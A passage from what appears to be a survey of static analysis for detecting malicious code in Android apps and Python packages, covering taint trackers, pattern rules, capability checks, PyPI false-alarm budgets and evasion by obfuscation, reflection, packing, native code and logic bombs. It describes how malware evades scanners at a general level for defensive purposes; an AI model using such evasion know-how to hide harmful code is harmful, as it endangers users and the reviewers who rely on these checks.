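The 14% figure is the most relevant for someone running FlowDroid on an unknown app. FlowDroid reached 55% with lists fitted to contain exactly the sources and sinks in the documented flows, which gave it part of the answer. A user could improve on the default list without knowing the flows in advance, but probably not by that much.

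Even these figures may overstate the tools' performance, because the tools themselves had found 54 of the 203 flows and the suite contains no obfuscated apps. The TaintBench project's website dates the four tool versions between April 2017 and January 2019, so current releases could do better or worse.

False alarms are harder to judge from this test. With its default list, FlowDroid reported none of the flows that the suite marks as false, but the suite does not cover everything a tool might report. In one example from Luo and colleagues, FlowDroid with default settings reported 23 flows in a fake banking app, 13 of them false. Of the 10 real ones, 8 only wrote sensitive data to the phone's log, which Android has protected from other apps since version 4.1. A reviewer who read all 23 alarms would have found perhaps two worth acting on.

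### Why FlowDroid missed so much

Much of the problem was FlowDroid's default list of sources and sinks. It had 89 sources and 133 sinks, but it included only 12 of the 44 different sources and 8 of the 44 different sinks used in the documented flows. If the method that reads the data is not on the list, the tracker never marks the data as tainted and so does not follow it.

Lengthening the list to catch more flows can also hide some. FlowDroid found 84 flows with one list for the whole suite and 102 with a shorter list for each app, although the longer list included everything on the shorter ones. In the newer version, Luo and colleagues found a case where the same data passed through one sink and then another. FlowDroid reported the first and apparently stopped following the data there. If the first sink is a harmless log entry and the second sends a text message, FlowDroid would report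 only the log entry.

Gaps in the call graph also played a part. For each documented flow, the researchers made a cut-down copy of the app containing little more than the code for that flow, with a guaranteed way to reach it. The 2017 FlowDroid then found 8 flows that it had missed in the full apps. (It lost others, because cutting down the apps caused new problems.)

The thefts were hard to detect mostly because they combined several ordinary features of Android programming. Of the 203 flows, about half passed through lifecycle methods, about a quarter crossed between components, and 175 involved more than one such feature. The original DroidBench apps mostly test one feature at a time, which is probably part of why FlowDroid does so much better on them. Deliberate hiding explains little of the difficulty, since only 5 flows involved reflection and 5 involved a payload that the app downloads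 while running.

The test also showed how flow sensitivity can fail. The researchers altered each app to erase the sensitive data immediately after reading it, so the theft could no longer happen. FlowDroid still reported 51 of the 102 flows it had found before.

Oddly, the newer versions did worse. With the lists fitted to the whole suite, the 2019 FlowDroid found half as many flows as the 2017 version. In seven of the apps it reported no entry point, though the older version had found one. The newer Amandroid ran out of time on 11 apps, against 1 for the older version. FlowDroid's developers could easily have overlooked the decline, because the two versions found almost the same number of leaks on DroidBench (96 and 95). A team that relies on such a tool should rerun its own tests on realistic apps before installing an update.

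### Planting leaks to find flaws

Several people had to read malware by hand to build TaintBench. Planting leaks yourself takes less work and also shows what a tool misses. *Discovering Flaws in Security-Focused Static Analysis Tools for Android using Systematic Mutation* (2018) does this with a framework called µSE, which inserts small data leaks at many places in real open-source apps and then runs the tool on them. If the tool fails to report a planted leak, a researcher investigates why.

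This exposed 13 previously undocumented flaws in FlowDroid, according to *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques* (2021), an extended version of the study. For example, FlowDroid 2.0 incorrectly modelled fragments, which are reusable parts of a screen and very common in Android apps, and could not trace leaks inside them. It also overlooked a method that Android calls when an app first creates a database.

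The researchers then checked six other taint trackers. *μSE* (2021), a short summary of the work, reports that each had at least one of FlowDroid's flaws, and that the flaws had spread to tools built on FlowDroid. Two trackers may therefore miss the same theft for the same reason, so running both is less of a safeguard than it seems. A later round of checks on two of the six, HornDroid and Argus (formerly Amandroid), found 12 more flaws.

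These are counts of flaws, not of missed thefts. The flaw with fragments could affect a great many apps and another flaw hardly any.

### Crashes on apps from Google Play

Zhang and colleagues tested FlowDroid on 25 apps from Google Play, which they chose because they could be sure of some of the flows. Some apps had a login screen, so they had to send the user's password over the internet. Others were known spyware. The researchers expected 82 flows in total. They gave FlowDroid up to three days and 256 GB of memory for each app, far more than most teams would use for a routine check.

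FlowDroid failed on 11 of the 25 apps, crashing on 10 and running out of memory on the other. In the 14 it finished, it found expected flows in only 2. In total it found 19 of the 82, and 15 of those were in a single app. It raised just two false alarms. The median time for the apps it finished was 11 minutes, but the longest took 20 hours. (The researchers dropped Amandroid from this test because its results changed from run to run.)

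FlowDroid missed 44 flows in the 14 apps it finished analysing. It missed 22 of them because it lacked rules for the Android methods involved. FlowDroid does not usually analyse Android's own code, so it needs a rule describing how taint passes through each Android method. In one of the researchers' examples, an app puts a password into a web request by calling a method for which FlowDroid had no rule. FlowDroid fell back on a general rule that left the request untainted, so it raised no alarm when the app sent the request. Another 16 flows went through the app's saved settings, where one part of the app stores a value and another reads it later, and FlowDroid does not connect the two.

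Zhang and colleagues used the January 2019 version of FlowDroid, the version that did so badly on TaintBench. The 2017 version might have done better here too. Many of the causes look fixable. Someone can write the missing rules, and the researchers reported the crashes to FlowDroid's developers. But Android and the libraries that apps use keep adding methods, so someone will have to keep writing new rules.

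### Comparing two versions of the same app

In all of these tests, a tracker judges an app from scratch. Judging a change may be easier. *Exploring the Use of Static and Dynamic Analysis to Improve the Performance* (da Costa, Medeiros and colleagues, 2021), a study of Android malware detection, used 96 pairs of apps, each made up of a harmless app and a version of it with malicious code added. In one pair, the malicious version of a racing game requests permission to send text messages, then uses it to send out the phone's identification number.

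The study ran FlowDroid on the harmless version of each app and treated every flow it reported as acceptable. It then ran FlowDroid on the malicious version and counted the malware as detected if the tool reported any new flows. This method detected 58 of the 96 malicious versions, or 60%.

da Costa and colleagues also tried dynamic analysis on the same pairs. They ran each app under a tool that operates it automatically, and looked for calls to sensitive Android methods that appeared only in the malicious version. The best of four such tools exposed 61 of the 96, and the worst 27. FlowDroid's result was therefore about as good as the best of them, without running the apps at all.

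Reviewing a coding agent's work is similar. The agent usually changes an existing program, and the reviewer has an earlier version that people trust. The reviewer only needs to check whether the change adds a flow that the task does not explain, rather than judge whether each of several hundred flows is legitimate. If the task was to fix the colour of a button, a new flow from the contact list to the network needs an explanation. The comparison also removes any false alarm that the tracker raises on both versions.

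The 60% is the share of malicious versions that FlowDroid caught. The study did not measure how often a harmless update would also add a flow. Developers often add features that send data, so the false alarm rate could be high, and a reviewer would want to know it before using this method to decide which updates to accept. The method also assumes that the earlier version is safe. If a program already sends the contact list to its own server for a good reason, a malicious change to the server's address might not show up as a new flow.

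### Harm without stolen data

Taint trackers find only harms that somebody has described as a flow from a source to a sink. In their original report, Fritz and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to leak private data, but plenty of malicious code has other aims. For example, the Scylla malware makes money by clicking on advertisements, which does not require any of the user's data.

Users can extend the lists to cover some of these harms. For instance, TaintBench includes flows in which data from the internet ends up in a text message. A user could similarly list incoming network data as a source and the method that deletes files as a sink. The tracker would then raise an alarm if a remote server could choose which files the app deletes.

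But suppose the program deletes the user's photo folder, and the folder's name is written in the code. The name did not come from the network, the contact list or any other source, so no tainted data reaches the delete method. Even a perfect taint tracker, with a complete call graph and a rule for every Android method, would raise no alarm. Ransomware, which encrypts the user's files and demands payment, does move data out of each file and back into it. Someone running the tracker could list that as a flow to report, but every text editor would match it too.

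## What do pattern rules and capability checks catch?

A pattern rule can catch the deleted photo folder that a taint tracker misses, because it flags every call to the delete method, wherever the folder's name came from. A capability check is broader because it lists every privileged operation the code can reach, such as deleting files or opening network connections. A person then judges whether the program needs them.

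### One rule, three ways of reading code

The simplest rules treat a program as plain text. A regular expression describes a pattern of characters, such as `os.system` followed by an opening bracket, and a scanner searches each file for it. YARA, a tool popular with malware analysts, can combine several patterns in one rule, for example by requiring a file to contain at least two of them.

Other tools first parse the text into a syntax tree, in which each node is a part of the program, such as a function call or a piece of quoted text. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes how the common ones work. Bandit builds the syntax tree of a Python program and runs security checks on it, while Semgrep uses rules that look like the code they match. CodeQL stores the program in a relational database, runs its rules as queries on that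 database, and can follow data from one function to another.

*The Snake is in the Grass* (Baguelin, 2023) shows a Semgrep rule from GuardDog, a free scanner for malicious packages made by the monitoring company Datadog. The rule flags any package that starts another program from `setup.py`, a file that can run when somebody installs a Python package. It looks for `os.system(...)` or `subprocess.Popen(...)`, where the three dots stand for any arguments.

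Suppose we apply the `os.system` half of this rule to a harmless calculator package (leaving out the import lines):

```text
     setup.py
1      # os.system("make docs") was too slow
2      print("We try to avoid os.system()")
3      def build_docs():
4          os.system("make docs")
5      helpers.greet()

     helpers.py
6      def greet():
7          os.system("echo Installing calculator")
```

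Only line 7 runs a command during installation, and all it does is print a greeting. Nothing calls `build_docs`, so line 4 never runs.

| Line | What it is | Text rule | Syntax-tree rule | Database query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A comment | Flags it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| 2 | Text that the program prints | Flags it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| 4 | A call that never runs | Flags it | Flags it | Ignores it |
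| 7 | A call that runs, in another file | Misses it | Misses it | Flags it |

The text rule flags a matching comment as if it were a call. The syntax-tree rule ignores comments but still flags calls that never run. Both rules miss line 7 because they cover only `setup.py`. If they covered every file, they would flag line 7, but also every other shell command in the package, including those that run only when the user asks for them.

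The query can look for calls to `os.system` that are reachable from `setup.py`, so it gets all four lines right. But it needs a call graph, and if the graph lacked the arrow from `setup.py` to `greet`, the query would miss line 7 too.

None of the three can determine that the greeting is harmless. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a rule matches its pattern whether or not the task requires the matched code, which leads to many false alarms.

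Real tools don't fit neatly into these three levels. Semgrep, for example, can also track taint, and Datadog used this in GuardDog's early rules to find code that steals data or downloads executable files.

### Why GuardDog went back to text matching

You might expect scanners to move towards reading code more exactly. GuardDog did the opposite in June 2026, when it replaced Semgrep with YARA. Datadog's *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026) explains that Semgrep used a lot of memory on large files and was slow on packages with many files. Datadog's Semgrep rules had also fitted known examples of malware too closely, so they tended to miss new ones. (That is a fault in the rules rather than in Semgrep, and YARA rules could have it too.)

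The old version listed all matches without ranking them. The new one has capability rules, which find things the code can do, such as making network connections, and threat rules, which find signs of a threat, such as a suspicious web address or the name of a file that usually holds passwords. According to GuardDog's project page, a package counts as high risk only if both kinds of rule match in the same file. This makes up for some of the crudeness of text matching. The comment on line 1 of the calculator might match a capability rule, but the package would not count as high risk because nothing in it looks like a threat.

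GuardDog then gives the package a score out of 10, based on how severe the worst finding is, how specific the matches are to malware, how much of a typical attack is present and how sophisticated it seems. In Datadog's demonstration, the popular package React scores 0 and a compromised version of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, scores 10. The LiteLLM sample comes from Datadog's own collection of known malware, so its score is weak evidence of how well GuardDog detects new attacks.

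*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on about 6,500 packages, roughly half of them malicious. When each detector was allowed to flag 1% of the harmless packages, the earlier GuardDog caught under 7% of the malicious ones. The paper's own detector, which uses machine learning to combine hundreds of static features such as counts of sensitive calls, caught 95%.

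### Listing what code is able to do

Android already has part of a capability list. An app must declare a permission in its manifest before Android will let it send text messages or read the contacts. An analyser with a table of which methods need which permissions can find where the app uses each permission. This is useful because Android grants permissions to the whole app. If a messaging app may read the contacts, every library inside it may too, and only the code shows which of them do.

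Ordinary desktop and server programs usually have no such manifest. In 2023 Google released Capslock, a tool that produces a similar list for Go programs. Somebody first has to label the functions in Go's standard library that do something privileged. Capslock then builds a call graph and reports each labelled function that the program or its dependencies can reach. *What's in a Package?* (2024) describes earlier work that did the same for Java, using labels that researchers assigned by hand.

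Google based Capslock, a tool it announced in 2023, on the principle of least privilege, which is that code should have only the access it needs. A logging library, for instance, should not be able to run commands from elsewhere.

Capslock's list of capabilities does not show intent. *Examples*, part of Google's documentation for the tool, applies Capslock to the payload from an August 2022 attack, in which someone copied thousands of GitHub projects and added code that sent out the user's environment variables and ran whatever commands came back. Capslock finds eight capabilities in the payload, which is a single short function. When Google ran Capslock on Capslock itself, it found seven, six of which were the same. The payload's other two capabilities were network access and changing the system's state, and many legitimate programs have both.

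Capslock also over-reports. Google's *Caveats* gives the example of a function that reads a file only if one of its arguments is `true`. Capslock treats every branch as reachable, so it reports file access even for a program that always passes `false`.

When Capslock cannot follow the code, it usually reports that as a capability too. Its list includes reflection, running other programs and code written in C. This is better than reporting nothing, as Soot, WALA and OPAL do when they fail to resolve a call, because a reviewer at least learns where the analysis stopped. There are exceptions, such as certain concurrency errors, which Capslock does not report even though they can in principle lead to any behaviour.

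### A calculator that gains network access

A team can compare capability lists between versions, just as it can compare data flows. Suppose it already trusts version 1.4 of a calculator and is checking version 1.5:

```text
calculator 1.4:   READ_SYSTEM_STATE
calculator 1.5:   READ_SYSTEM_STATE, NETWORK

new: NETWORK
     calculator.Convert
     rates.Fetch
     net/http.Get
```

The path shows that a new currency converter downloads exchange rates. That may well be fine, but the arithmetic itself doesn't need network access, so somebody should check what `rates.Fetch` sends. They can do this without reading the rest of the update.

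git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026), a tool built on Capslock, automates the comparison. It stores a list of the program's current capabilities and stops the build if a later version has a new one. A team could use it to check each change that a coding agent makes, including changes to dependencies. But its documentation expects most projects to ignore file and network access, because these produce too many alarms, and to watch for rarer capabilities such as running other programs. A team that followed this advice would get no alarm about the calculator.

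Comparing capabilities, like comparing data flows, fails if the program already had the access. If a malicious update makes a backup tool send the user's files to a thief's server, the list of capabilities stays the same. Large programs often have broad access. For Trillian, a Google project for tamper-evident logs, deps.dev lists 12 kinds of capability, including file access, network access and running other programs, so a malicious update would have trouble adding a new one.

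capcheck can also work function by function, and raise an alarm when a new function reaches a capability that the package already had. This narrows the gap, though the documentation warns that the stored list becomes much larger and changes more often. It would not help with the backup tool if the attacker changed only the address.

*You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023) tested a system for packages on npm, the main public repository for JavaScript. The system works out which capabilities a package needs and blocks any others when the program runs. Harmless updates mostly kept working, while malicious ones often needed new capabilities and failed. To get around this, an attacker would have to find a package that already had the right capabilities.

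It therefore helps to keep a separate list for each package. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) describes a tool that watches the running program and raises an alarm when a package does something outside its own list. In tests with malicious behaviour planted in the dependencies of five large Go projects, the tool identified the malicious package in 98% of cases, against 32% for monitoring that used one list for the whole program. With a single list, a package can misuse any access that some other part of the program needs. Because GoLeash is a dynamic tool, the 98% result is weak evidence of how well Capslock would do, but the reason for keeping separate lists applies to both.

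### 47 signs of a malicious Python package

To write good rules, you need to know what malicious code looks like. Ryan and colleagues sorted the harmful statements in their 370 PyPI packages into 47 indicators, which occurred 2,962 times. The indicators fall into seven types: when the code runs, how it runs, theft of data, changes to the system, network activity, hiding, and misleading information about the package.

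We can also group them by what a rule would need to find them. Here are some examples, with the number of occurrences.

| What a rule would need | Indicators |
|---|---|
| A recognisable call or piece of text | Ignoring errors (384), running shell commands (244), decoding disguised text (226) |
| A link between two statements | Sending out stolen data (114), downloading a payload (37) |
| The package's name or author | Suspicious author details (222), a popular package's name with a word added (18) |
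| A list of known bad addresses | Sending data to a suspicious domain (36) |
| An idea of what the package is for | A decoy purpose (153), a dependency that doesn't fit (29) |

Most of the 47 belong in the first two rows, so a rule can express them. The last row is hard to express as a rule. For example, one package in the collection describes itself as a library for building text interfaces, but that description is a decoy. Somebody has to compare the description with what the code does to see this, and no fixed pattern captures that comparison.

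A rule that can match an indicator may still be useless for finding malicious code. The most common indicator, code that ignores errors, is easy to match, but honest programmers often write such code too. Ryan and colleagues studied only malicious packages, so their counts don't show which indicators are rare in harmless ones.

They also looked for pairs of indicators that follow each other in the code, and plan to turn these into Semgrep or CodeQL rules. A pair should be more distinctive than either indicator alone. In their strongest result, code connects to a cryptocurrency mining pool and then moves a file about 31 times as often as expected by chance. But connections to mining pools appear only twice in the whole dataset, so this result rests on at most two cases. The next strongest pair starts with code that turns off a security check on web connections, which appears six times. These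 pairs are reasonable ideas for rules, but they still need to be tested on other packages, including harmless ones.

Rules can also miss malicious code by checking the wrong file. Most of the indicators in that sample were in `setup.py`, which seems to support rules like the one in the calculator example, but more recent malware may be different. Of 92 malicious packages that Montaruli and colleagues caught on PyPI in spring 2025, only 35 had their harmful code in `setup.py`. They suggest that attackers may be avoiding the file because scanners check it.

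### How many false alarms will PyPI accept?

In February 2020, PyPI introduced a check that scanned `setup.py` in uploaded packages with four YARA rules. Its administrators switched the check off two years later. To find out why, Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed two people from the PyPI maintainer community and an academic researcher for *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), later published as *Bad Snakes* (2023).

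The main reason was false alarms. Administrators were willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, at roughly a minute each, and they already used all of that time removing about 20 malicious packages a week. PyPI received about 20,000 releases a week, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 15% of them would have required another 50 hours of review a week. Vu and colleagues conclude that a scanner should wrongly flag at most 0.001% of harmless packages, or about one release every five weeks. The administrators did not mind missing some malware, since many malicious packages have almost no downloads. They mainly wanted to get rid of frequent, crude attacks.

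The researchers then tested three scanners on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. The table shows the share of packages that set off at least one alarm.

| Scanner and files read | Malicious | Popular | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI's own check, `setup.py` only | 59% | 33% | 15% |
| OSS Detect Backdoor, `setup.py` only | 51% | 42% | 33% |
| Bandit4Mal, `setup.py` only | 67% | 80% | 70% |
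| PyPI's own check, all Python files | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| OSS Detect Backdoor, all Python files | 85% | 97% | 77% |
| Bandit4Mal, all Python files | 91% | 97% | 85% |

When the scanners read all the files, popular packages were more likely than malware to trigger an alarm, probably because they contain far more code. OSS Detect Backdoor, a Microsoft tool, raised 124,267 alarms on a single popular package. Requiring several alarms before flagging a package didn't solve the problem, because the scanners then missed much more of the malware.

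Bandit4Mal reads the syntax tree and the other two match text, yet Bandit4Mal had the most false alarms. The three tools also have different rules, so this only suggests that the choice of patterns matters more than how precisely a tool reads the code. In PyPI's own check, the rules for starting another program during installation, like the one in the calculator example, fired about equally often on malicious and harmless packages. A rule for network activity during installation did better.

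Newer detectors do far better but still don't meet the 0.001% target. *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 packages uploaded over about five weeks, and 113 of those flagged were malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test packages that made suspicious but harmless calls, and 6 were pranks, such as a package that displays "Crazy Thursday" on the user's screen. The number of malicious packages it missed is unknown.

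Montaruli and colleagues ran their detector on 91,949 releases over 37 days in 2025. Using public databases and their own checks, they counted 216 malicious releases. The table shows how the results changed with the number of false alarms they allowed.

| Harmless releases it may flag | Malicious releases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 81 |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 781 |
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 9,152 |

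At the strictest setting, a PyPI administrator would spend about 33 minutes a week reviewing alarms, and more than half of the malware would still get through. The paper argues that this setting suits PyPI because the false alarms would take only about 15 minutes a week, but an administrator would have to review every alarm to find out which are false.

PyPI leaves most of the scanning of new packages to security companies and independent researchers, who deal with the false alarms themselves and report what they find. PyPI (2025) says it processed more than 2,000 malware reports that year, 66% of them within 4 hours and 92% within a day. This works less well for popular packages. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, and PyPI quarantined them two and a half hours after the upload. By then people had downloaded them more than 119,000 times, according to PyPI's incident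 report on the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks (April 2026). In the report, PyPI recommends that developers set their tools to ignore any release less than a few days old, except for urgent security fixes.

A team that uses a coding agent has an easier job than PyPI because it needs to check only the packages it installs. Montaruli and colleagues tested their detector with a large software company that used 584 Python packages, which had 1,596 releases over 37 days. Even at the 10% setting, the detector raised 46 false alarms, or a little over one a day. None of the packages came under attack during that time, so the test could not show how many attacks the detector would have caught.

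## Which payloads stay hidden from static analysis, and what can be done about them?

Taint trackers, pattern rules and capability lists only work on code they can read. An attacker can try to evade them by calling methods indirectly, fetching the payload after installation, or writing it in a language the tool does not handle. Honest developers use the same techniques for ordinary reasons, so finding hidden code is not enough to identify an attack.

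### Hard to read, or hard to analyse?

Obfuscation means rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is harder to read or analyse. The most common kind, renaming, mostly affects reading. For example, the small program that stole the contact list put it in a parcel and passed the parcel to a method called `upload`. The program would work just as well if the parcel were called `a` and the method `b`. Those names would give a human reader fewer hints, but they wouldn't affect a taint tracker, which follows data from one variable to the next regardless of name. The app must also call Android's own methods by their real names, so the tracker's lists of sources and sinks still match those calls.

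If an app encrypts a method's name and decrypts it only while running, the analyser cannot determine which method to link the call to in the call graph.

| Technique | Effect on a person reading the code | Effect on a taint tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming classes, methods and variables | Removes the hints that names give | Almost none |
| Adding jumps, and branches that never run | Makes the order of events hard to follow | Slower analysis, perhaps more false alarms |
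| Encrypting ordinary text | Removes clues such as web addresses | Little, since the data takes the same route |
| Encrypting the name of a method that the app calls | Hides which method runs | Loses the call and whatever lies behind it |
| Packing the whole program | Hides nearly everything | Leaves almost nothing to analyse |

Obfuscation is common in Google Play apps. *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2025) trained classifiers to detect it and ran them on 548,967 free apps last updated between 2016 and 2023. The classifiers marked 56% of the apps as obfuscated. The share was about 66% for 2023 and over 90% for the 1,000 top-ranked apps. A rule that treated obfuscation as a sign of malice would therefore flag most of the store's popular apps.

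Among the obfuscated apps, the classifiers found renaming in 99.6%, altered control flow in 81% and encrypted strings in 63%. The 81% looks too high, because the same study attributes 41% of the obfuscated apps to ProGuard, which it describes as able to rename and optimise code but not to obfuscate control flow. Unless many developers used a second tool, at most 59% of the apps could have obfuscated control flow. The classifier detects altered control flow by counting a few kinds of instruction, so it may have misclassified ProGuard's optimisation as obfuscation.

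The overall figure also depends on what counts as an obfuscated app. *Eight Years of Rider Measurement in the Android Malware Ecosystem* (2018) cites an earlier study which found that fewer than 25% of Google Play apps had been obfuscated by their main developer. Part of the gap between that and the overall figure is probably due to libraries, which can already be obfuscated when developers add them to an app.

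Renaming does stop analysts from recognising a library by its name. When Samhi and colleagues listed the ten methods that call graph tools missed most often, five had obfuscated names, and the researchers could not tell where those five came from.

### Reflection

When a program uses reflection to call a method whose name it works out at run time, the analyser can't link the call to its target in the call graph, because the code doesn't show which method is called.

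Most uses of reflection are innocent. In *Taming Reflection* (2021), Sun, Li and colleagues describe a 3D game that uses it to check whether the phone's version of Android includes text-to-speech. They found reflection in 438 of 500 apps, but counted any use of Java's reflection classes, including requests for a class's name, which don't run any of its code. Only 223 of the apps, or 45%, used `invoke`, which runs a method selected through reflection.

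DroidRA tries to work out the targets of reflective calls before the app runs. If an app builds a method's name by joining "set" and "Volume", DroidRA follows both pieces of text through the program and concludes that the app calls `setVolume`. It also has to track which class goes with which method. If one branch chooses `start` in the class `Radio` and another chooses `stop` in the class `Alarm`, there are two possible calls. An analyser that tracked classes and methods separately would list four, two of which could never happen.

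When DroidRA cannot find a method's name, it looks for a method that fits the information it has, such as the only one in the class that takes two strings. It then makes a copy of the app with an ordinary call beside each reflective one. FlowDroid, or any similar tool, can follow the ordinary calls without handling reflection.

DroidRA failed on 152 of 1,000 apps from Google Play. In the other 848, it reached 13,073 reflective calls and produced a target for 11,646 of them, or 89%. Some of those targets were wrong. In ten apps the researchers checked by hand, DroidRA was accurate for 345 of the 437 calls it reached, or 79%.

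How much this helps depends on the app. On 13 small test apps with one leak each, the taint tracker IccTA found 1 leak on its own and 12 with DroidRA. On 100 real apps that used reflection and had at least one known leak, the median gain was one leak. In the later call graph study, across the 126 apps that every tool could analyse, FlowDroid's points-to analysis missed 247,577 of the methods that ran, and DroidRA reduced this to 243,570, an improvement of under 2%. With class hierarchy analysis, there was no improvement.

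So reflection is probably a minor cause of missing code in ordinary apps, but an individual app can still use it to hide something. In an app called org.bl.cadone, DroidRA added 14,664 calls to the call graph. These led to 16 sensitive Android methods that the analysis had not reached before, and Sun and colleagues suspect that the app used reflection to hide them.

No static tool can resolve a name that isn't in the code. One of the apps in the study reads a class name from a configuration file while running. DroidRA and another static tool could not resolve the call, but a tool that also ran the app could. *Ripple* (2016) addresses cases where some of the information is missing, and resolves more of them than tracking text alone does. On 17 popular apps, Ripple let FlowDroid find hundreds of leaks it would otherwise have missed.

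### Code that arrives after the program starts

A method called by reflection is usually in the app already, but with dynamic code loading, the app fetches or unpacks code after it has started, so the analyzer may have no code to add to the call graph. Developers use dynamic loading for features that users buy separately, among other things.

Loading code at runtime is common enough that it does not distinguish malware. *A Family of Droids* (2018) compared the calls apps made to Android while running with the calls in their installed code. In 90% of the malware samples, about 99.5% of the calls were absent from the installed code, compared with about 97% in harmless apps. Both figures seem too high for loaded code alone to explain, and the recordings may have included calls that Android made internally. Either way, the difference between the two groups is small.

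An analyser can look for extra code that is already inside the app. DroidRA opens the app's archives, even those with misleading file names, and checks whether they contain Android bytecode. It found extra code in 348 of 1,000 malicious apps, though such code could be an ordinary library rather than a payload. Much of it was shared, since the 1,014 archives had only 74 different names, and one library appeared in 115 apps.

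An analyser cannot examine code that is still on a server. DroidRA partly compensates by writing a stand-in for each missing method that it knows the app calls by reflection. If the app passes the contact list to the missing method, the stand-in returns a value that contains the contacts, so a taint tracker can keep following them and raise an alarm if the app later sends that value. But if the missing method itself sends the contacts, the stand-in does not help detect it.

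It is hard to know how many thefts work this way. Few of the flows in TaintBench involve a downloaded payload, but Luo and colleagues could document only thefts whose code they had.

### Packed programs and encrypted text

Packing compresses or encrypts a program's code and adds a small piece of code that restores it when the program starts. A static analyser then finds only that small piece and a block of meaningless data. Companies sell packers to protect apps from copying and tampering.

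Packing seems to be rare in ordinary apps. Samhi and colleagues detected only two packed apps in their sample of 1,000 from 2023, both using the commercial product DexProtector. Packing is more of a problem in malware. Ruggia, Possemato and colleagues found in *The Dark Side of Native Code on Android* that malicious apps load far more libraries associated with packing than popular harmless apps do.

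The usual remedy is to run the program and let it unpack itself. *DexLego* (2018) describes a system that collects an app's bytecode as the phone executes it, then reassembles it into a new file for a static analyser to read. This can also recover dynamically loaded code, but only the code that ran, so it shares the main weakness of dynamic analysis.

Encrypted text mainly hinders tools that search for particular words, such as a rule that looks for a known bad web address. It also hinders tools that resolve calls by name. In one test app with disguised method names, two tools that trace calls out of native code each missed both calls they should have found.

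An attacker who encrypts the text must also include code in the program to decrypt it. A rule can flag that code even if nobody knows what the text says.

### Native code

Android apps can include native code, usually written in C or C++ and compiled into instructions for the phone's processor. Games and video apps use it for speed. An analyser that reads only bytecode can detect data going into a native function, but not what the function does with it. It also misses any bytecode method that only native code calls.

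*JuCify* (Samhi, Gao and colleagues, 2021) found native libraries in 44% of 2.6 million harmless apps and 73% of 174,342 malicious ones, all from 2015 to 2020. *A Risk Estimation Study of Native Code Vulnerabilities in Android Applications* (2024) found them in 38% of 100,000 apps.

JuCify merges the call graphs of an app's bytecode and native code into one that FlowDroid can use. It finds the calls between them, in both directions, through symbolic execution, which means working through code with unknown values in place of real inputs.

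A taint tracker also needs a model of what each native function does with its data. JuCify bases this model on data types, without translating the processor instructions. If a native function could obtain the phone's identification number as text, and it returns text, JuCify treats the number as a possible return value.

The researchers tested this on 11 small apps, 9 of which leaked data through native code. FlowDroid alone found none of the leaks. With JuCify it found all 9, but it also raised false alarms on the 2 harmless apps. Because it flagged every app, the test shows that JuCify can carry taint across the boundary with native code but gives little evidence that it can tell a leak from a harmless message.

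JuCify's gains in real apps were modest. It changed the call graphs of 565 out of 1,000 malicious apps with native libraries, and in 54 of those it reached a total of 122 bytecode methods that had previously looked like dead code. Among 1,000 harmless apps, it found 34 such methods in 18 apps. The important discoveries included malware that used native code to hide its calls to a payment library.

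Analysis can also be too slow. When Ruggia and colleagues tried the symbolic execution tool that JuCify relies on, it often failed to finish analysing a library from a popular app within an hour. They wrote their own analyser, ANDani, and ran it on 97,829 malicious apps from 2010 to 2021 and 15,647 of the most downloaded harmless apps, all of which used native code.

In the harmless apps, ANDani found a route from the app's bytecode to 91% of the native functions. In malware, this share fell from 81% in 2013 to 21% in 2021. The researchers think malicious apps increasingly load extra bytecode while running and call the native functions from there. An analyst who follows the calls from the installed bytecode would therefore miss most of the native functions in recent malware.

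Antivirus products did not make up for this. Ruggia and colleagues created malicious samples with well-known exploits in their native code and submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. Half of the samples went undetected, and only one engine caught the others.

### Payloads in files that the tool does not open

Sometimes the code is readable but the analyser doesn't scan it, as with the call graph tools that read only an app's first bytecode file. A scanner that checks native libraries only in the standard folder would also miss files, because about 85% of the malicious apps in Ruggia and colleagues' collection had native files elsewhere. Of the harmless apps, 78% kept all their native files in the standard folder. More than 5% of the native files in the malware were inside archives or had names that suggested another file type, such as a picture.

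This is probably the easiest gap to fix. A scanner can open every file and identify its type from the contents rather than the name. It still needs an analyser for each language it finds, and someone has to decide what to do with files that match no known type.

The best-known case outside Android is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. An attacker spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project, then hid the payload in binary files that looked like test data. A script in the released packages extracted the payload during the build, so analysing only the project's C source code would not have revealed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

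### Logic bombs

A logic bomb is harmful code that runs only when a chosen condition holds, such as a certain date. It is mainly a way to beat dynamic analysis, since testers may never meet the condition. A static analyser follows both branches of an `if`, so it can often reach the harmful code. (Android may also check the condition itself, which is the case that Archer was built for.)

A logic bomb is hard to distinguish from the thousands of ordinary conditions in an app, since a calendar app, for example, also runs some code only on particular dates.

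Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues (2016), in *TriggerScope*, narrowed the search to conditions that check the time, the phone's location or an incoming text message in a suspiciously specific way and control a sensitive operation. Their tool caught all the malware in a small test set, had a false positive rate of 0.38% on 9,582 harmless apps from Google Play, and found two previously unknown backdoors. But when Samhi and Bartel (2021) built an open-source version and ran it on more than 500,000 apps, they could get a similarly low rate only with major compromises, such as removing about 90% of the sensitive methods from the list the tool checks.

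*Difuzer* (2021) describes a tool that looks for conditions guarding sensitive operations, then uses machine learning to pick out the unusual ones. About 99% of its reports were suspicious hidden operations, but only about 30% of those were logic bombs. Someone would still have to read the code to identify the logic bombs, but the reports would show them where to start.

### Reporting that something is hidden

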